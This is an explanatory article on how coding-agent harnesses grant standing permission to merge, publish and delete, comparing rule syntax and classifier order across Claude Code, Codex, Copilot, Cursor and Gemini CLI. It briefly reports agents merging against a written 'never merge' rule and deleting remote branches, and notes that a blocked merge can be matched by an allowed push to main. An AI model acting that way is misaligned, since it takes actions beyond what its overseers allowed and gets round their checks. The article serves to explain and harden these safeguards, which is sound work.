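# Standing permission for coding agents to merge, publish and delete without asking

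## How a coding agent gets permission to act

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by running commands, editing files and calling web services. Companies that sell coding agents, including Anthropic (Claude Code), OpenAI (Codex) and GitHub (Copilot), build a permission system into each one that determines which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. A person can also approve actions in advance with a standing permission, a saved rule that covers every later action of the same kind.

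Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug that prints the wrong date on invoices. The agent finds and corrects the faulty line, runs the tests and uploads the change to GitHub, where the team keeps its code. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the team's shared version of the program. Finally, it runs `gh pr merge 412`, which adds the change to that version. The developer had not mentioned merging, but the agent didn't ask for permission because some weeks earlier, while working on a different change, the developer had saved a rule that allows every command beginning with `gh pr merge`.

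### The agent, the harness and the repository

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool, such as a shell or a file editor, and supplies the input. In the invoice case, the tool is the shell and the input is the merge command for `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. The program around the model, called the harness, receives the request and decides whether to run it. If it runs the request, it passes the output back to the model as more text, and the model writes its next call. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

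A team can write "never merge" in the instructions file that the model reads when a session begins. That sentence will influence which calls the model writes, but it has no effect on which calls the harness runs. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the manual page on saved rules, says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces those rules.

A repository holds a project's files and their history. A commit is one recorded set of changes, and a branch is a named line of commits. One branch, usually called `main`, holds the version that everyone builds on, and many companies automatically send whatever reaches `main` to customers. A developer or an agent therefore works on a separate branch, pushes its commits to the server and opens a pull request against `main`. The latest commit in the pull request is its head commit.

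Colleagues can then read the change and approve it, and GitHub records the approval. Automated checks run the tests or scan for security problems, and the repository's owners can require some of these checks to pass before the pull request can merge. Merging adds the commits to `main`, and other people receive them the next time they update their copy of the project.

### Three places where a merge can stop

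Between the model's request and the changed `main` branch, the merge command passes the harness, possibly a second model, and the server.

The harness compares the command with the saved rules. If a deny rule matches, the harness blocks the command. If an ask rule matches, the harness shows a permission prompt, which asks the person at the keyboard before the command runs. If an allow rule matches, the harness runs the command without a prompt. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode, a setting for the whole session. In the invoice case an allow rule matches, so the harness runs the command.

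Codex stops the same command differently. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers. The first is a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files a command can write and whether it can reach the network. The second is an approval policy, which sets when Codex must ask. On a developer's machine, the sandbox blocks network access by default. A merge has to reach GitHub, so it needs approval under the defaults, even if nobody considered merges when setting Codex up.

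Some harnesses also have a model reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks an action in place of a person. Claude Code's reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier, lets an agent push to the repository it is working in and open a pull request that fits the user's request. By default it blocks merging a pull request that no human has approved. The invoice case fits that default exactly, but the default would not have helped because the classifier never received the command. Claude Code applies saved rules first, and a command that matches an allow rule is approved without going to the classifier.

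The order has exceptions. In the model-reviewed mode, Claude Code sets aside allow rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one covering every shell command. A rule for `gh pr merge` is narrow enough to stay in force. Another exception applies in Claude Code's optional sandbox, where a command has no network access unless the agent lists the hosts it needs. A command with such a list goes to the classifier even when an allow rule matches, because the rule covers the command and not the hosts. If a developer had turned the sandbox on, the classifier might therefore have reviewed the merge despite the allow rule.

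The server is the last place where permission is checked. The merge command reaches GitHub with a credential, usually a token that stands for an account. GitHub checks whether that account may write to the repository and whether the target branch has branch protection, meaning conditions GitHub enforces, such as an approval or passing checks. If the agent uses the developer's own login, as it does when it runs `gh` on the developer's machine, GitHub can identify only the developer's account, so it applies the same conditions as if the developer had typed the command.

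Whether an automated merge succeeds can depend on the account that runs it. *Why Dependabot auto-merge fails on protected branches (and how to fix it)* (Claerhout, 2026) describes a workflow that approves and merges routine updates to a project's software libraries. The workflow runs under GitHub's built-in automation account, on a branch that only listed accounts may push to. The approval succeeds, but the merge fails with an error that the user is not authorized for the protected branch, because GitHub treats merging, unlike approving, as a push. The workflow file is correct, and no local permission setting would change the result.

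The server can also enforce a rule that agents have broken when it was only a written instruction. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a software project with one human member, where agents write most of the code and the instructions file said that an agent never merges. On 24 September 2026 an agent merged a change anyway. Four days later Grazier made the rule a permission on the server, and an agent that tries to merge now gets the reply `permission_denied`. No agent had merged again by mid-November. This is the owner's own account of a single repository over seven weeks, but the mechanism is general, because the server refuses the merge however the model interprets its instructions.

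An external action is one that people or systems outside the agent's own workspace can see or are affected by, such as merging, posting a comment, publishing a package or deleting a remote branch. These actions all go through the same places, though the server at the end can differ. A package, for example, goes to the registry that distributes it. Standing permissions can let an external action through without the harness, the classifier or the server pausing it. In the invoice case, the harness had an allow rule, the classifier never received the command, and GitHub found a valid account and no unmet conditions on the branch.

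Three different parties may have produced that result. The developer saved the rule, Anthropic chose the order in which rules and the classifier apply, and the repository's administrator did not require approval for merges into `main`. They could all have made these choices without considering that an agent might merge its own work.

### Permission modes

A permission mode determines which actions run without a prompt when no saved rule applies. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code. The table below covers the four main ones, and its last two columns show what happens to the invoice merge in each mode with the sandbox off.

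| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Merge, no saved rule | Merge, saved allow rule |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Reading only; most other actions need a yes | Prompt | Runs |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the working directory | Prompt | Runs |
| Auto | Reading, edits in the working directory, and whatever the classifier approves | Classifier decides | Runs, no review |
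| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no checks | Runs | Runs |

Deny rules block matching calls in every mode, including bypass, and a command that matches an ask rule never runs without a prompt. Of the remaining two modes, plan mode has the agent research and propose a change before editing anything, while `dontAsk`, meant for scripts, denies any call that would otherwise prompt the user. In `dontAsk` mode, a merge runs only if someone has approved it beforehand, typically through an allow rule.

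Claude Code's default starting mode changed in 2026. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave asking before commands and file changes as the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic's release notes for 28 September extend this to every plan and provider for interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Since autumn 2026, a person who opens Claude Code without configuring it therefore works with a model reviewer. A command-line flag or a settings file can set a different starting mode, and an organization can switch auto mode off. In current versions, scripted runs start in Manual mode, and because nobody is there to answer, the harness denies any call that needs approval and has not been approved.

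GitHub has moved in the same direction with Copilot. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* that GitHub made a feature called assisted permissions generally available on 26 October. A model evaluates each request to run a command, open a web address or use a file path. Requests that it classes as clearly safe go ahead, and the rest go to the person. In Claude Code, by contrast, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way. Claude Code prompts the person only after repeated blocks.

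### Standing permission and approval of a single action

The permission prompt offers both kinds of consent. Anthropic's example, for the command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, lists "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands that begin the same way, a switch to auto mode, and "No". "Yes" approves only the command shown. If the user chooses "don't ask again", the harness also writes an allow rule into a settings file, and the rule applies in every later session in that repository.

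Some approvals in Claude Code fall short of standing permission. If a person tells it to stop asking about file edits, that approval lasts only until the session ends. A typed approval in auto mode is usually narrower. If the classifier has blocked a forced push, which overwrites commits on the server, the person can clear the block by naming the action and the branch. According to Anthropic, that approval covers one forced push, and the classifier blocks the next one unless the person said the approval was standing.

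A person can also create a standing permission by writing the rule by hand, without waiting for a prompt. A team can keep its permission settings in the repository, so that every developer who works there shares them. A developer may then be relying on permission that a colleague granted.

Approving a single merge means approving a particular pull request at a particular time. The prompt shows the command with the pull request's number, 412, so the person can look it up, read the head commit, see whether the checks have passed, and say no. A standing permission for `gh pr merge` doesn't specify a pull request, so it also covers pull requests and commits that did not exist when the person saved it. It doesn't instruct the agent to merge anything. In the invoice case, the decision to merge came from the model, and the rule only removed the prompt that would have asked the developer to approve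 it.

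## Which actions are hard to undo or visible to others

How much a missing prompt matters depends on what the command does. `npm test` and `gh pr merge 412` are both one-line shell commands, and a developer can save an allow rule for either in the same way. If the agent runs the tests at a bad moment, it wastes a minute. If it merges at a bad moment, the mistake can reach customers. Four questions bring out the difference:

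1. Can someone restore the earlier state, and who? A developer can undo an edit on their own machine. Restoring deleted cloud storage may take an administrator with a backup, and sometimes nobody can do it.
2. Who sees the action or gets a notification? Deleting a comment does not recall the emails that went out when it appeared.
3. Does the action change something other people share, such as the `main` branch, a database or a package they install?
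4. Does it start further automation? GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists the events that can start a workflow, meaning a scripted job attached to the repository. They include a new comment, a deleted branch and a closed pull request.

An action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its effects, even if they can restore the files. The table below applies the four questions to fifteen actions, assuming a company repository that tests every push and deploys whatever reaches `main`. The answers will differ for other repositories, sometimes a lot.

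| Action | Who can restore the earlier state? | Who sees it? | Shared? | Starts automation? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Edit a local file | The developer, if an earlier commit has the old version | Nobody else | No | No |
| Commit | The developer | Nobody else until a push | No | Local scripts at most |
| Push to a working branch | The developer, though others may have copies | Anyone who can read the repository | Only if others use the branch | Tests |
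| Push to the default branch | Anyone with write access, by a further commit; files only | The whole team | Yes | Tests, deployment |
| Force push | Whoever still has the overwritten commits | Anyone using the branch | Often | Tests |
| Open a pull request | The developer can close it, but its page remains | Reviewers and followers | Yes, the review queue | Tests |
| Comment | The developer can delete it, but not the emails | Participants and followers | Yes, the discussion | Yes, if a bot reads comments |
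| Approve a pull request | Someone with write access can dismiss the approval before the merge | Author and participants | Yes, it counts toward merging | Can release a waiting merge |
| Merge | Anyone with write access, by a revert; files only | The whole team | Yes | Tests, deployment, publishing |
| Delete a remote branch | Whoever still has its commits | Anyone who uses it | Often | Sometimes |
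| Publish a package or release | Nobody, once others have installed it | Everyone, if public | Yes | Other projects' automatic updates |
| Deploy to production | Someone with deployment access, for the code only | Customers | Yes | Often |
| Migrate a production database | An administrator, with a backup or a reverse script | Customers, if it fails | Yes | Seldom |
| Delete cloud storage | An administrator, if a backup exists | Whoever needs the files | Usually | Sometimes |
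| Post a public snippet | The developer can delete it, but not other people's copies | Anyone who finds it | No | Seldom |

The first two actions stay on the developer's machine, and version control makes them easy to undo. From the first push onward, undoing an action may depend on other people. In one case from Anthropic's log of agent incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a name pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only local branches. A colleague who still has the commits can restore a deleted branch by pushing it again, but the user may not know who has them.

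### Merging and reverting

Suppose the fix in pull request 412 is wrong. It prints the right date for customers in Europe but yesterday's date for customers in California. The pull request also contains a migration, a script that converts old invoice dates in the database to a new format. The company deploys whatever reaches `main` and publishes the invoice code as a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. The agent merges at 14:00, and the developer notices the error at 14:40.

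To undo a merge, a developer with write permission opens the pull request's page and clicks Revert. According to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*, this creates a new pull request that reverses the merge, and somebody then has to merge that one too. If the reversal conflicts with colleagues' later changes, the developer may have to revert individual commits by hand. Once the revert is merged, the faulty lines are gone from `main`.

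The faulty version keeps running until another deployment replaces it, and how long that takes depends on how the company ships its code. GitHub (2023) contrasts two arrangements. In one, a deployment starts from `main` after the merge, so rolling back means repeating the whole process, from a new branch to a new merge. In the other, which GitHub uses for its own code, engineers deploy the pull request's branch, check that it works and then merge. To roll back, they deploy `main`, which still holds the previous version. The same command, `gh pr merge 412`, therefore changes what customers are using under the first arrangement but only records a change that is already live under the second. Under either arrangement, a rollback can't recall the invoices that went out with the wrong date.

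The database is also still in its new format, because reverting removes the migration script from the repository but doesn't run anything against the database. The older code may fail to read the converted dates. Someone has to write a second migration or restore a backup, and restoring a backup from before 14:00 can lose the orders that arrived afterwards.

The package is harder still to take back. Under npm's policy, nobody can change a published version or reuse its version number. The owner can withdraw a new package within 72 hours, but only if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Withdrawal can't be undone. An owner who can't withdraw a version can mark it as deprecated, which warns people who download it but leaves it available. In the example, the practical remedy is to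 publish a corrected version and hope that other projects update.

Finally, GitHub has notified the colleagues who follow the repository. The pull request's page names the developer as the person who merged it, because the agent used the developer's login. The revert adds a second entry to that history without changing the first.

A one-person project with no deployment, database or published package has almost none of these problems, and a revert restores nearly everything that matters. How easily a merge can be undone depends on the repository's automation, which a developer who sees the merge command in a prompt may never have read.

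### Comments that work as commands

A comment can instruct a program to act, although posting one looks like the mildest external action in the table. Some programs read each new comment, look for a trigger phrase, check who wrote it and then act with their own credentials.

In the Rust programming language's repositories that use a merge queue, commenting `@rustbot merge` adds a pull request to the queue, according to Rust Forge's *Merge*. *Auto-Merger*, a manual page for the RAPIDS data-science libraries, describes a bot that merges a pull request immediately if someone comments `/merge` and the merge conditions hold. The bot ignores the comment if it contains any other text. GitHub's deployment tool starts a production deployment when someone comments `.deploy`. Atlantis, a program that manages cloud infrastructure through pull requests, responds to the comment `atlantis apply` by running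 `terraform apply`, which creates, changes or deletes the servers and databases described in the pull request. An agent that posts this comment needs no cloud credentials, because Atlantis has them.

These bots check permissions. Rust's accepts the command only from people with write access or a delegated right to merge. But an agent that comments through the developer's login passes the same checks as the developer. A developer might save an allow rule for `gh pr comment` so that the agent can answer reviewers, and that rule would also let the agent merge in one repository and deploy in another. A deny rule for `gh pr merge` would not match the comment.

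In ordinary workflows, the account used also affects whether an action can start further workflows. GitHub gives each workflow a built-in token, and most events a workflow causes with that token do not start other workflows, but events caused through a person's login don't have this limit.

The effect of a comment can also change. Until January 2026, a developer could merge an automated library update by commenting `@dependabot merge`. GitHub (2026) then retired that command and several related ones.

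*mergedog* (ezyang, 2026) describes a small program that uses language models to get approved pull requests through the tests of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The program checks whether test failures are real, fixes simple ones, and stops at the point where a person can take over by commenting `@pytorchbot merge`. This division of labour depends on treating that comment as a merge.

### What Claude Code's classifier blocks and allows

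Anthropic publishes the default rules for Claude Code's classifier, which take account of commands in comments. The table below shows the rules as of November 2026 for the actions classified above. They apply in auto mode when no saved rule already covers the action.

| Action | Default treatment |
| :--- | :--- |
| Edit a file in the working directory | Runs without review, apart from protected files |
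| Commit | No general rule; blocks amending a commit from before the session |
| Push to a working branch | Allows |
| Push to the default branch | Allows |
| Force push | Blocks |
| Open a pull request | Allows if it fits the request and stays in the same repository |
| Comment | No general rule; blocks a comment that is a command to automation |
| Approve a pull request | Blocks approval of Claude's own |
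| Merge | Blocks if no human has approved the pull request |
| Delete a remote branch | No specific rule; a general one blocks deleting resources that Claude did not create and the user did not name |
| Publish a package | No general rule; blocks including content from sensitive files |
| Deploy to production or migrate its database | Blocks |
| Delete cloud storage | Blocks mass deletion |
| Post a public snippet | Blocks content from a private repository |

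These defaults mostly follow the four questions. The classifier blocks actions that destroy data or reach customers, and allows those a developer can easily reverse. Oddly, no published rule specifically covers package publishing, which is among the hardest actions to undo. The classifier still reviews publishing commands and can block one that goes beyond the user's request.

The larger mismatch is that the classifier blocks an unapproved merge but allows a direct push to the default branch, even though both put new commits on `main`. If a company deploys from `main`, either can change what customers see. The push is arguably worse because it skips the pull request, along with its discussion and Revert button.

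Anthropic loosened its rule on pushing to the default branch during 2026. In March, an Anthropic engineering post listed "pushing directly to main" with production deployments among the blocked actions, under the heading of bypassing review or affecting others. The exception for pushes then covered only the session's working branch. By November it covered every branch of the current repository, including the default one. The classifier still separately judges pushes to a branch whose name suggests deployment or publication, such as `production` or `gh-pages`, unless that branch is the default. A push to a `main` branch that deploys to production therefore gets less scrutiny than a push to a non-default branch called `production`.

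There is a plausible case for the newer default. Many people who work alone push to `main` all day, and blocking each push would encourage them to turn the checks off. On a team, though, an agent whose merge the classifier has blocked can get nearly the same result with a command the classifier allows. Anthropic's March post says each block comes with an instruction not to work around it, but a saved ask or deny rule for pushes, or branch protection on the server, is more dependable.

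OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what Codex's model reviewer should block in terms of harms rather than commands. The reviewer should block "destructive actions with significant risk of irreversible damage", leaks of private data, searches for credentials and broad weakening of security. An unapproved merge of an ordinary bug fix doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The exact policy is in Codex's public source code, and an organization can replace parts of the policy.

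### Tool annotations and their limits

Besides running shell commands, an agent can act through tools that outside services supply. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to such services. An MCP server, such as one for a code host or a calendar, offers a list of tools, and the harness passes the model's calls to the server. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach annotations to each tool, including four yes-or-no hints about what the tool does.

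The Model Context Protocol schema defines four hints about a tool's behavior. `readOnlyHint` means that the tool changes nothing. `destructiveHint` means that it may delete or overwrite things rather than only add to them. `idempotentHint` means that repeating the same call has no additional effect. `openWorldHint` means that the tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does and a private memory store does not. If a server supplies no hints, the default assumption is that the tool may change, delete or overwrite things, may have additional effects if repeated, and may deal with outside entities.

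These hints cover only part of what a person would want to know before approving a merge. A tool that posts comments only adds text, so its author can truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false, even though a comment might be the deployment command `atlantis apply`. The annotation applies to the tool rather than the individual call, so a thank-you note has the same annotation as a deployment command. No hint indicates whether a call will change something colleagues share or start other automation. A merge that the agent runs as a shell command has no merge-specific annotation.

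The protocol also doesn't check that a tool behaves as its annotations declare, so a server can declare a tool read-only and then delete the user's files when the harness calls it. The schema therefore warns that clients should never make decisions about tool use based on annotations from untrusted servers. When Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, reviewed the original proposal, he asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. The maintainers explain on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that the compromise was to treat every annotation as a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. They recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

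Hints are still useful when the server is trustworthy, such as one a company runs for its own staff. A harness can then skip the prompt for read-only tools and require one for destructive tools. Codex uses annotations to help decide which MCP calls need approval. But the maintainers report that many servers supply no annotations and that most clients treat installing a server as enough reason to trust it. If such a client skips prompts for tools marked read-only, the server's author in effect decides which calls run without the user's approval.

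### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives an estimate based on a sample of 998,481 tool calls. Customers' agents made these calls through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own products. Claude classified each call from its context, including the instructions and the preceding conversation. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

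Claude classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It identified some human involvement in 73% of calls and at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, in 80%. Anthropic concluded that most agent actions are low-risk and reversible.

The 0.8% figure comes to about 8,000 calls in the sample. The share of tasks that include an irreversible step could be much larger, because an agent fixing a bug may read and edit files dozens of times before it merges once. Anthropic could not measure the share of tasks because it has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions. The 0.8% figure also depends on what counts as irreversible, since a reviewer who looked only at whether the files could be restored would class most merges as reversible.

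The 73% figure for calls with human involvement is an upper bound. When Anthropic's researchers checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Human involvement "in some way" also doesn't mean that someone approved the particular action. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. The figure also misses some oversight, since a customer may review an agent's output later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests rather than real actions.

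Anthropic measured approval habits in Claude Code, where it can follow whole sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Part of the rise may reflect people switching away from Manual mode, which was then the default. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to automate from the start. The measure counts only full automatic approval, so it leaves out developers who approve most actions by hand but have saved a rule that lets Claude merge without asking.

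Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This works well when an agent spends twenty minutes on the wrong approach, but a merge can finish in seconds, and a person who interrupts after seeing it is usually too late to stop it.

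## How saved rules are written, matched and kept

A merge can finish before anyone interrupts it, so a lot depends on the rules a developer saved beforehand. Claude Code keeps these rules as lines of text in a settings file. The file below is an invented example made of ordinary entries:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(git status *)",
      "Bash(npm test *)",
      "Bash(git push *)",
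      "Bash(gh pr *)",
      "mcp__github__*"
    ]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the shell tool, the text in parentheses is a pattern for commands, and the asterisk stands for any text. The last entry covers every tool from an MCP server that the developer has named `github`. The file contains no ask or deny rules.

| Entry | Likely purpose | What else it covers |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| `Bash(git status *)` | See which files have changed | Nothing of consequence |
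| `Bash(npm test *)` | Run the tests | Whatever the project defines as its test script, now or later |
| `Bash(git push *)` | Upload a working branch | Pushing to `main`, force pushing, deleting remote branches, pushing a tag that starts a release |
| `Bash(gh pr *)` | Read a pull request and its check results | Commenting, approving, closing, merging |
| `mcp__github__*` | Look up issues and pull requests | Merging, approving, changing and deleting files, creating repositories, starting workflows |

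The first entry isn't even needed, because Claude Code already runs read-only `git` commands without a prompt. The last three all cover external actions.

GitHub's *gh-pr* manual page (2026) lists 18 subcommands under `gh pr`. Five only read data: `list`, `status`, `checks`, `diff` and `view`. A sixth, `checkout`, changes only the developer's own copy of the code. The other twelve, including `comment`, `review`, `close` and `merge`, change something on GitHub. The `--repo` option selects a different repository, so a rule that allows all `gh pr` commands also lets an agent merge pull requests in other repositories that the developer's login can write to.

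The rule can also come to allow more commands after the developer saves it. An older copy of GitHub's online manual page *gh pr* has no `revert` subcommand. A `Bash(gh pr *)` rule saved at that time now also allows `gh pr revert`.

Claude Tips' web page *Auto-Approve Safe Bash Commands Selectively* includes this entry, `Bash(gh pr *)`, in a list meant to approve only commands that read. The same list denies `git push` and `npm publish`, so it presumably wasn't meant to let an agent merge. This is a single page, and it doesn't show how many people have copied the list.

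### Rules for MCP tools

The entry `mcp__github__*` is even broader. In June 2026, GitHub's MCP server offered the tools `merge_pull_request`, `push_files`, `delete_file` and `create_repository`. It also offered `create_gist`, which posts a snippet and can make it public, and `assign_copilot_to_issue`, which assigns an issue to a second coding agent. The wildcard covers whichever of these the developer's server provides, and any tools GitHub adds later.

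A developer can name tools one at a time instead, but a single tool may perform several actions. GitHub (2025) combined four tools for reviewing pull requests into one, `pull_request_review_write`, whose `method` parameter selects the operation. An allow rule for that tool covers drafting, submitting and deleting a review. A developer can't narrow the rule to one method in Claude Code's settings files, because Claude Code skips any MCP rule with parentheses in those files. A deny rule can match an MCP tool's parameter only if the developer passes the rule as an option when starting Claude Code.

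That change also affected rules that named the old tools. If a deny rule names a tool that no longer exists, the rule matches nothing. Claude Code normally warns at startup about unknown tool names in deny and ask rules, but it exempts names that contain an underscore, and every MCP tool's name contains one. So the developer may not notice that the rule has stopped working.

### How Claude Code matches a command

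Suppose the agent working on the invoice bug writes `timeout 60 npm test && gh pr merge 412`. This line runs the tests for up to a minute and merges the pull request if they pass. According to Anthropic's manual page on permissions, Claude Code handles such a line as follows:

1. It splits the line at `&&` into two commands. It also splits at `||`, semicolons, pipes and line breaks.
2. It removes certain wrappers whose only job is to run another command. Here it removes `timeout 60`, which leaves `npm test`.
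3. It checks the deny rules. If either command matches one, it blocks the whole line.
4. It checks the ask rules. If either command matches one, it prompts the developer.
5. It checks the allow rules. The line runs without a prompt only if each command matches an allow rule or is read-only.

With the example file, `npm test` matches the second entry and `gh pr merge 412` matches the fourth, so the whole line runs. If the line ended in `npm publish` instead, no allow rule would match that part, and the permission mode would determine what happens. In Manual mode, the developer would see a prompt.

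A rule without an asterisk matches one exact command, so `Bash(gh pr merge 412)` would allow only that merge. A rule ending in an asterisk matches any command that begins with the words before it. `Bash(gh pr view *)` allows viewing pull requests, `Bash(gh pr *)` allows everything under `gh pr`, and `Bash(gh *)` allows everything the program can do.

Anthropic advises putting the asterisk after the subcommand, the word that determines what the program does. That is the second word in its example, `git log`, but the third in `gh pr view` and `gh pr merge`. Someone who always puts the asterisk after the second word will write `Bash(gh pr *)`, which allows merging as well as viewing.

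Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. Suppose a developer wants to be asked about every pull request command except viewing, so they put `Bash(gh pr *)` under ask and `Bash(gh pr view *)` under allow. Claude Code still prompts for every view, because the ask rule matches first. A broad allow rule can be combined with a narrow ask or deny rule for merging, because Claude Code checks the narrow rule first.

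The same order applies across settings files. If a developer's personal settings allow a command and the project's settings deny it, Claude Code blocks it. An organization can also distribute managed settings, which its developers can't override.

Two kinds of add-on, hooks and mods, can change the outcome. A hook is a script that inspects a tool call before the call runs. It can block a call that an allow rule covers, but it can't approve one that a deny rule blocks. A mod is an installed extension that can also decide whether a tool call is allowed. It can approve a call despite a deny rule if the machine has no managed settings and the developer isn't signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

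### What "don't ask again" saves

In the invoice case, the saved rule was `Bash(gh pr merge *)`. When a developer saves such a rule from a prompt, Claude Code normally writes it to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the repository's top folder. The rule also applies to later sessions in the repository's subfolders and worktrees. A worktree is an extra working copy of the repository, usually on its own branch, and developers use worktrees to run several agents side by side. Saving a rule from one agent's prompt therefore gives the same permission to agents the developer starts later in the other copies.

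Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow, so the developer could have read `gh pr merge *` on the screen before accepting it.

When a developer chooses "don't ask again" for several commands joined together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Suppose a developer with no saved rules does this for `npm test && gh pr merge 412`. That command merges only if the tests pass, but Claude Code saves one rule for the tests and another for merging, and neither rule includes the condition. In a later session, the agent can merge without running the tests.

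A rule consists of a tool name and, optionally, a pattern. It has no field for an expiry date, a reason or the pull request that prompted it, and it stays in force until someone removes it. The command `/permissions` lists every rule in force and the file it comes from. A rule deleted there stops applying at the agent's next tool call.

Developers can also write rules by hand. Personal rules go in `~/.claude/settings.json` and apply to all of a developer's projects. A team's shared rules go in `.claude/settings.json` inside the repository. Before Claude Code applies allow rules from that shared file, it lists them in a dialog and asks the developer to trust the folder. It applies shared ask and deny rules immediately, since they can only restrict the agent.

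### Codex's prefix rules

Codex compares a command with its rules word by word instead of matching a text pattern. A rule that allows viewing and listing pull requests looks like this:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    match = ["gh pr view 412"],
    not_match = ["gh pr merge 412"],
)
```

The pattern lists, in order, the words a command must begin with, and the inner brackets give alternatives for the third word. Anything may follow these words. The pattern covers two of the 18 subcommands that `Bash(gh pr *)` covers. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows that the company uses the same pattern internally, with a note that the rule is for read-only inspection.

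The `match` and `not_match` lines are tests that Codex runs when it loads the file. If someone later shortened the pattern to `["gh", "pr"]`, the `not_match` test would fail. Developers can also run `codex execpolicy check` to see which decision the rules give for any command.

The rule above doesn't state a decision. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the default is `allow`, which means Codex runs the command outside the sandbox without a prompt. The other decisions are `prompt` and `forbidden`. If several rules match, the strictest decision applies, which has the same effect as Claude Code's order of deny, ask, allow.

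Allowing a command therefore does more in Codex than in Claude Code. An allow rule for `gh pr merge` removes the prompt and gives the command network access, which the default sandbox would block. For a command that works inside the sandbox, such as a typical test run, an allow rule may save no prompts and only remove the sandbox's protection.

Like Claude Code, Codex splits simple chains of commands and checks each part. If a script uses more complicated shell features, such as variables or loops, Codex treats the whole script as a single command, so an allow rule for one command inside it doesn't approve the rest.

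When a developer adds a command to the allow list from a Codex session, Codex saves the rule in a personal file, `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`. It loads that file in every project, so the approval applies more widely than one saved from a Claude Code prompt. A developer who allows merging in a hobby project, where a mistake does little harm, also allows it in their employer's repository on the same machine.

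When Codex asks to run a command outside the sandbox, it can also suggest a prefix for the developer to save as a rule. OpenAI tells users to review the prefix carefully before accepting it. The prefix could cover much more than the command Codex is asking to run. A prefix of `["gh", "pr", "merge"]` covers all merges, while `["gh", "pr"]` would also cover approvals and comments.

### Rules in Cursor, Copilot CLI and Gemini CLI

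Three other widely used tools have similar rules. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, Copilot CLI is GitHub's command-line agent, and Gemini CLI is Google's. The table shows how a developer would allow every `git` command, including `git push`, in each tool.

| Tool | Rule for every `git` command | If rules conflict | Where an approval from a prompt goes |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
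| Claude Code | `Bash(git *)` | Deny, then ask, then allow | A file in the repository |
| Codex | `pattern = ["git"]` | Strictest decision wins | A personal file, for all projects |
| Cursor | `git` | The file has only allow lists | The allow list in Cursor's settings |
| Copilot CLI | `shell(git:*)` | Deny wins | A personal file, for that repository |
| Gemini CLI | `commandPrefix = "git"` | Highest priority number wins | A rule for all future sessions |

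Cursor's *permissions.json reference* describes a file with one allow list for terminal commands and another for MCP tools. The file has no deny list, but a developer can add plain-English instructions for Cursor's model reviewer. Cursor's examples are broad. One allows `git` as a whole, and another, `github:*`, allows every tool from a server named `github`. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that calls on the allow list run immediately, even in the mode with a model reviewer. Claude Code treats allowed calls in much the same way. Separate protections in Cursor, such as one against deleting files, can still require approval.

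In Copilot CLI, a deny rule overrides even the option that allows everything. An example in GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* allows all `git` commands except `git push`. Rules set as startup options last for one session. An approval such as "don't ask again in this repo" lasts for that repository, and `/reset-allowed-tools` clears it. A developer can allow a whole MCP server by giving only its name, according to GitHub's *Command-line commands*.

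Gemini CLI is the exception on precedence, because an allow rule can override a deny rule. Google's *Policy engine* gives each rule a priority from 0 to 999, and the program computes

final priority = tier + priority / 1000

The tier is 4 for a user's own rules and 5 for an administrator's. Suppose a user denies `gh pr merge` with priority 100 and allows `gh pr` with priority 200. The deny rule gets 4.100 and the allow rule gets 4.200, so the allow rule takes precedence and the agent can merge without asking. An administrator's deny rule would get at least 5.000 and override the user's allow rule.

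If a Gemini CLI user chooses "Allow for all future sessions", the program saves a rule that applies in the current mode and every more permissive one. An approval given in plan mode, which is meant for read-only research, therefore applies in all four modes. Rules can also match a tool's annotations, such as `readOnlyHint`, so a user can allow every tool that a trusted server marks as read-only without naming each one.

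### The limits of matching on text

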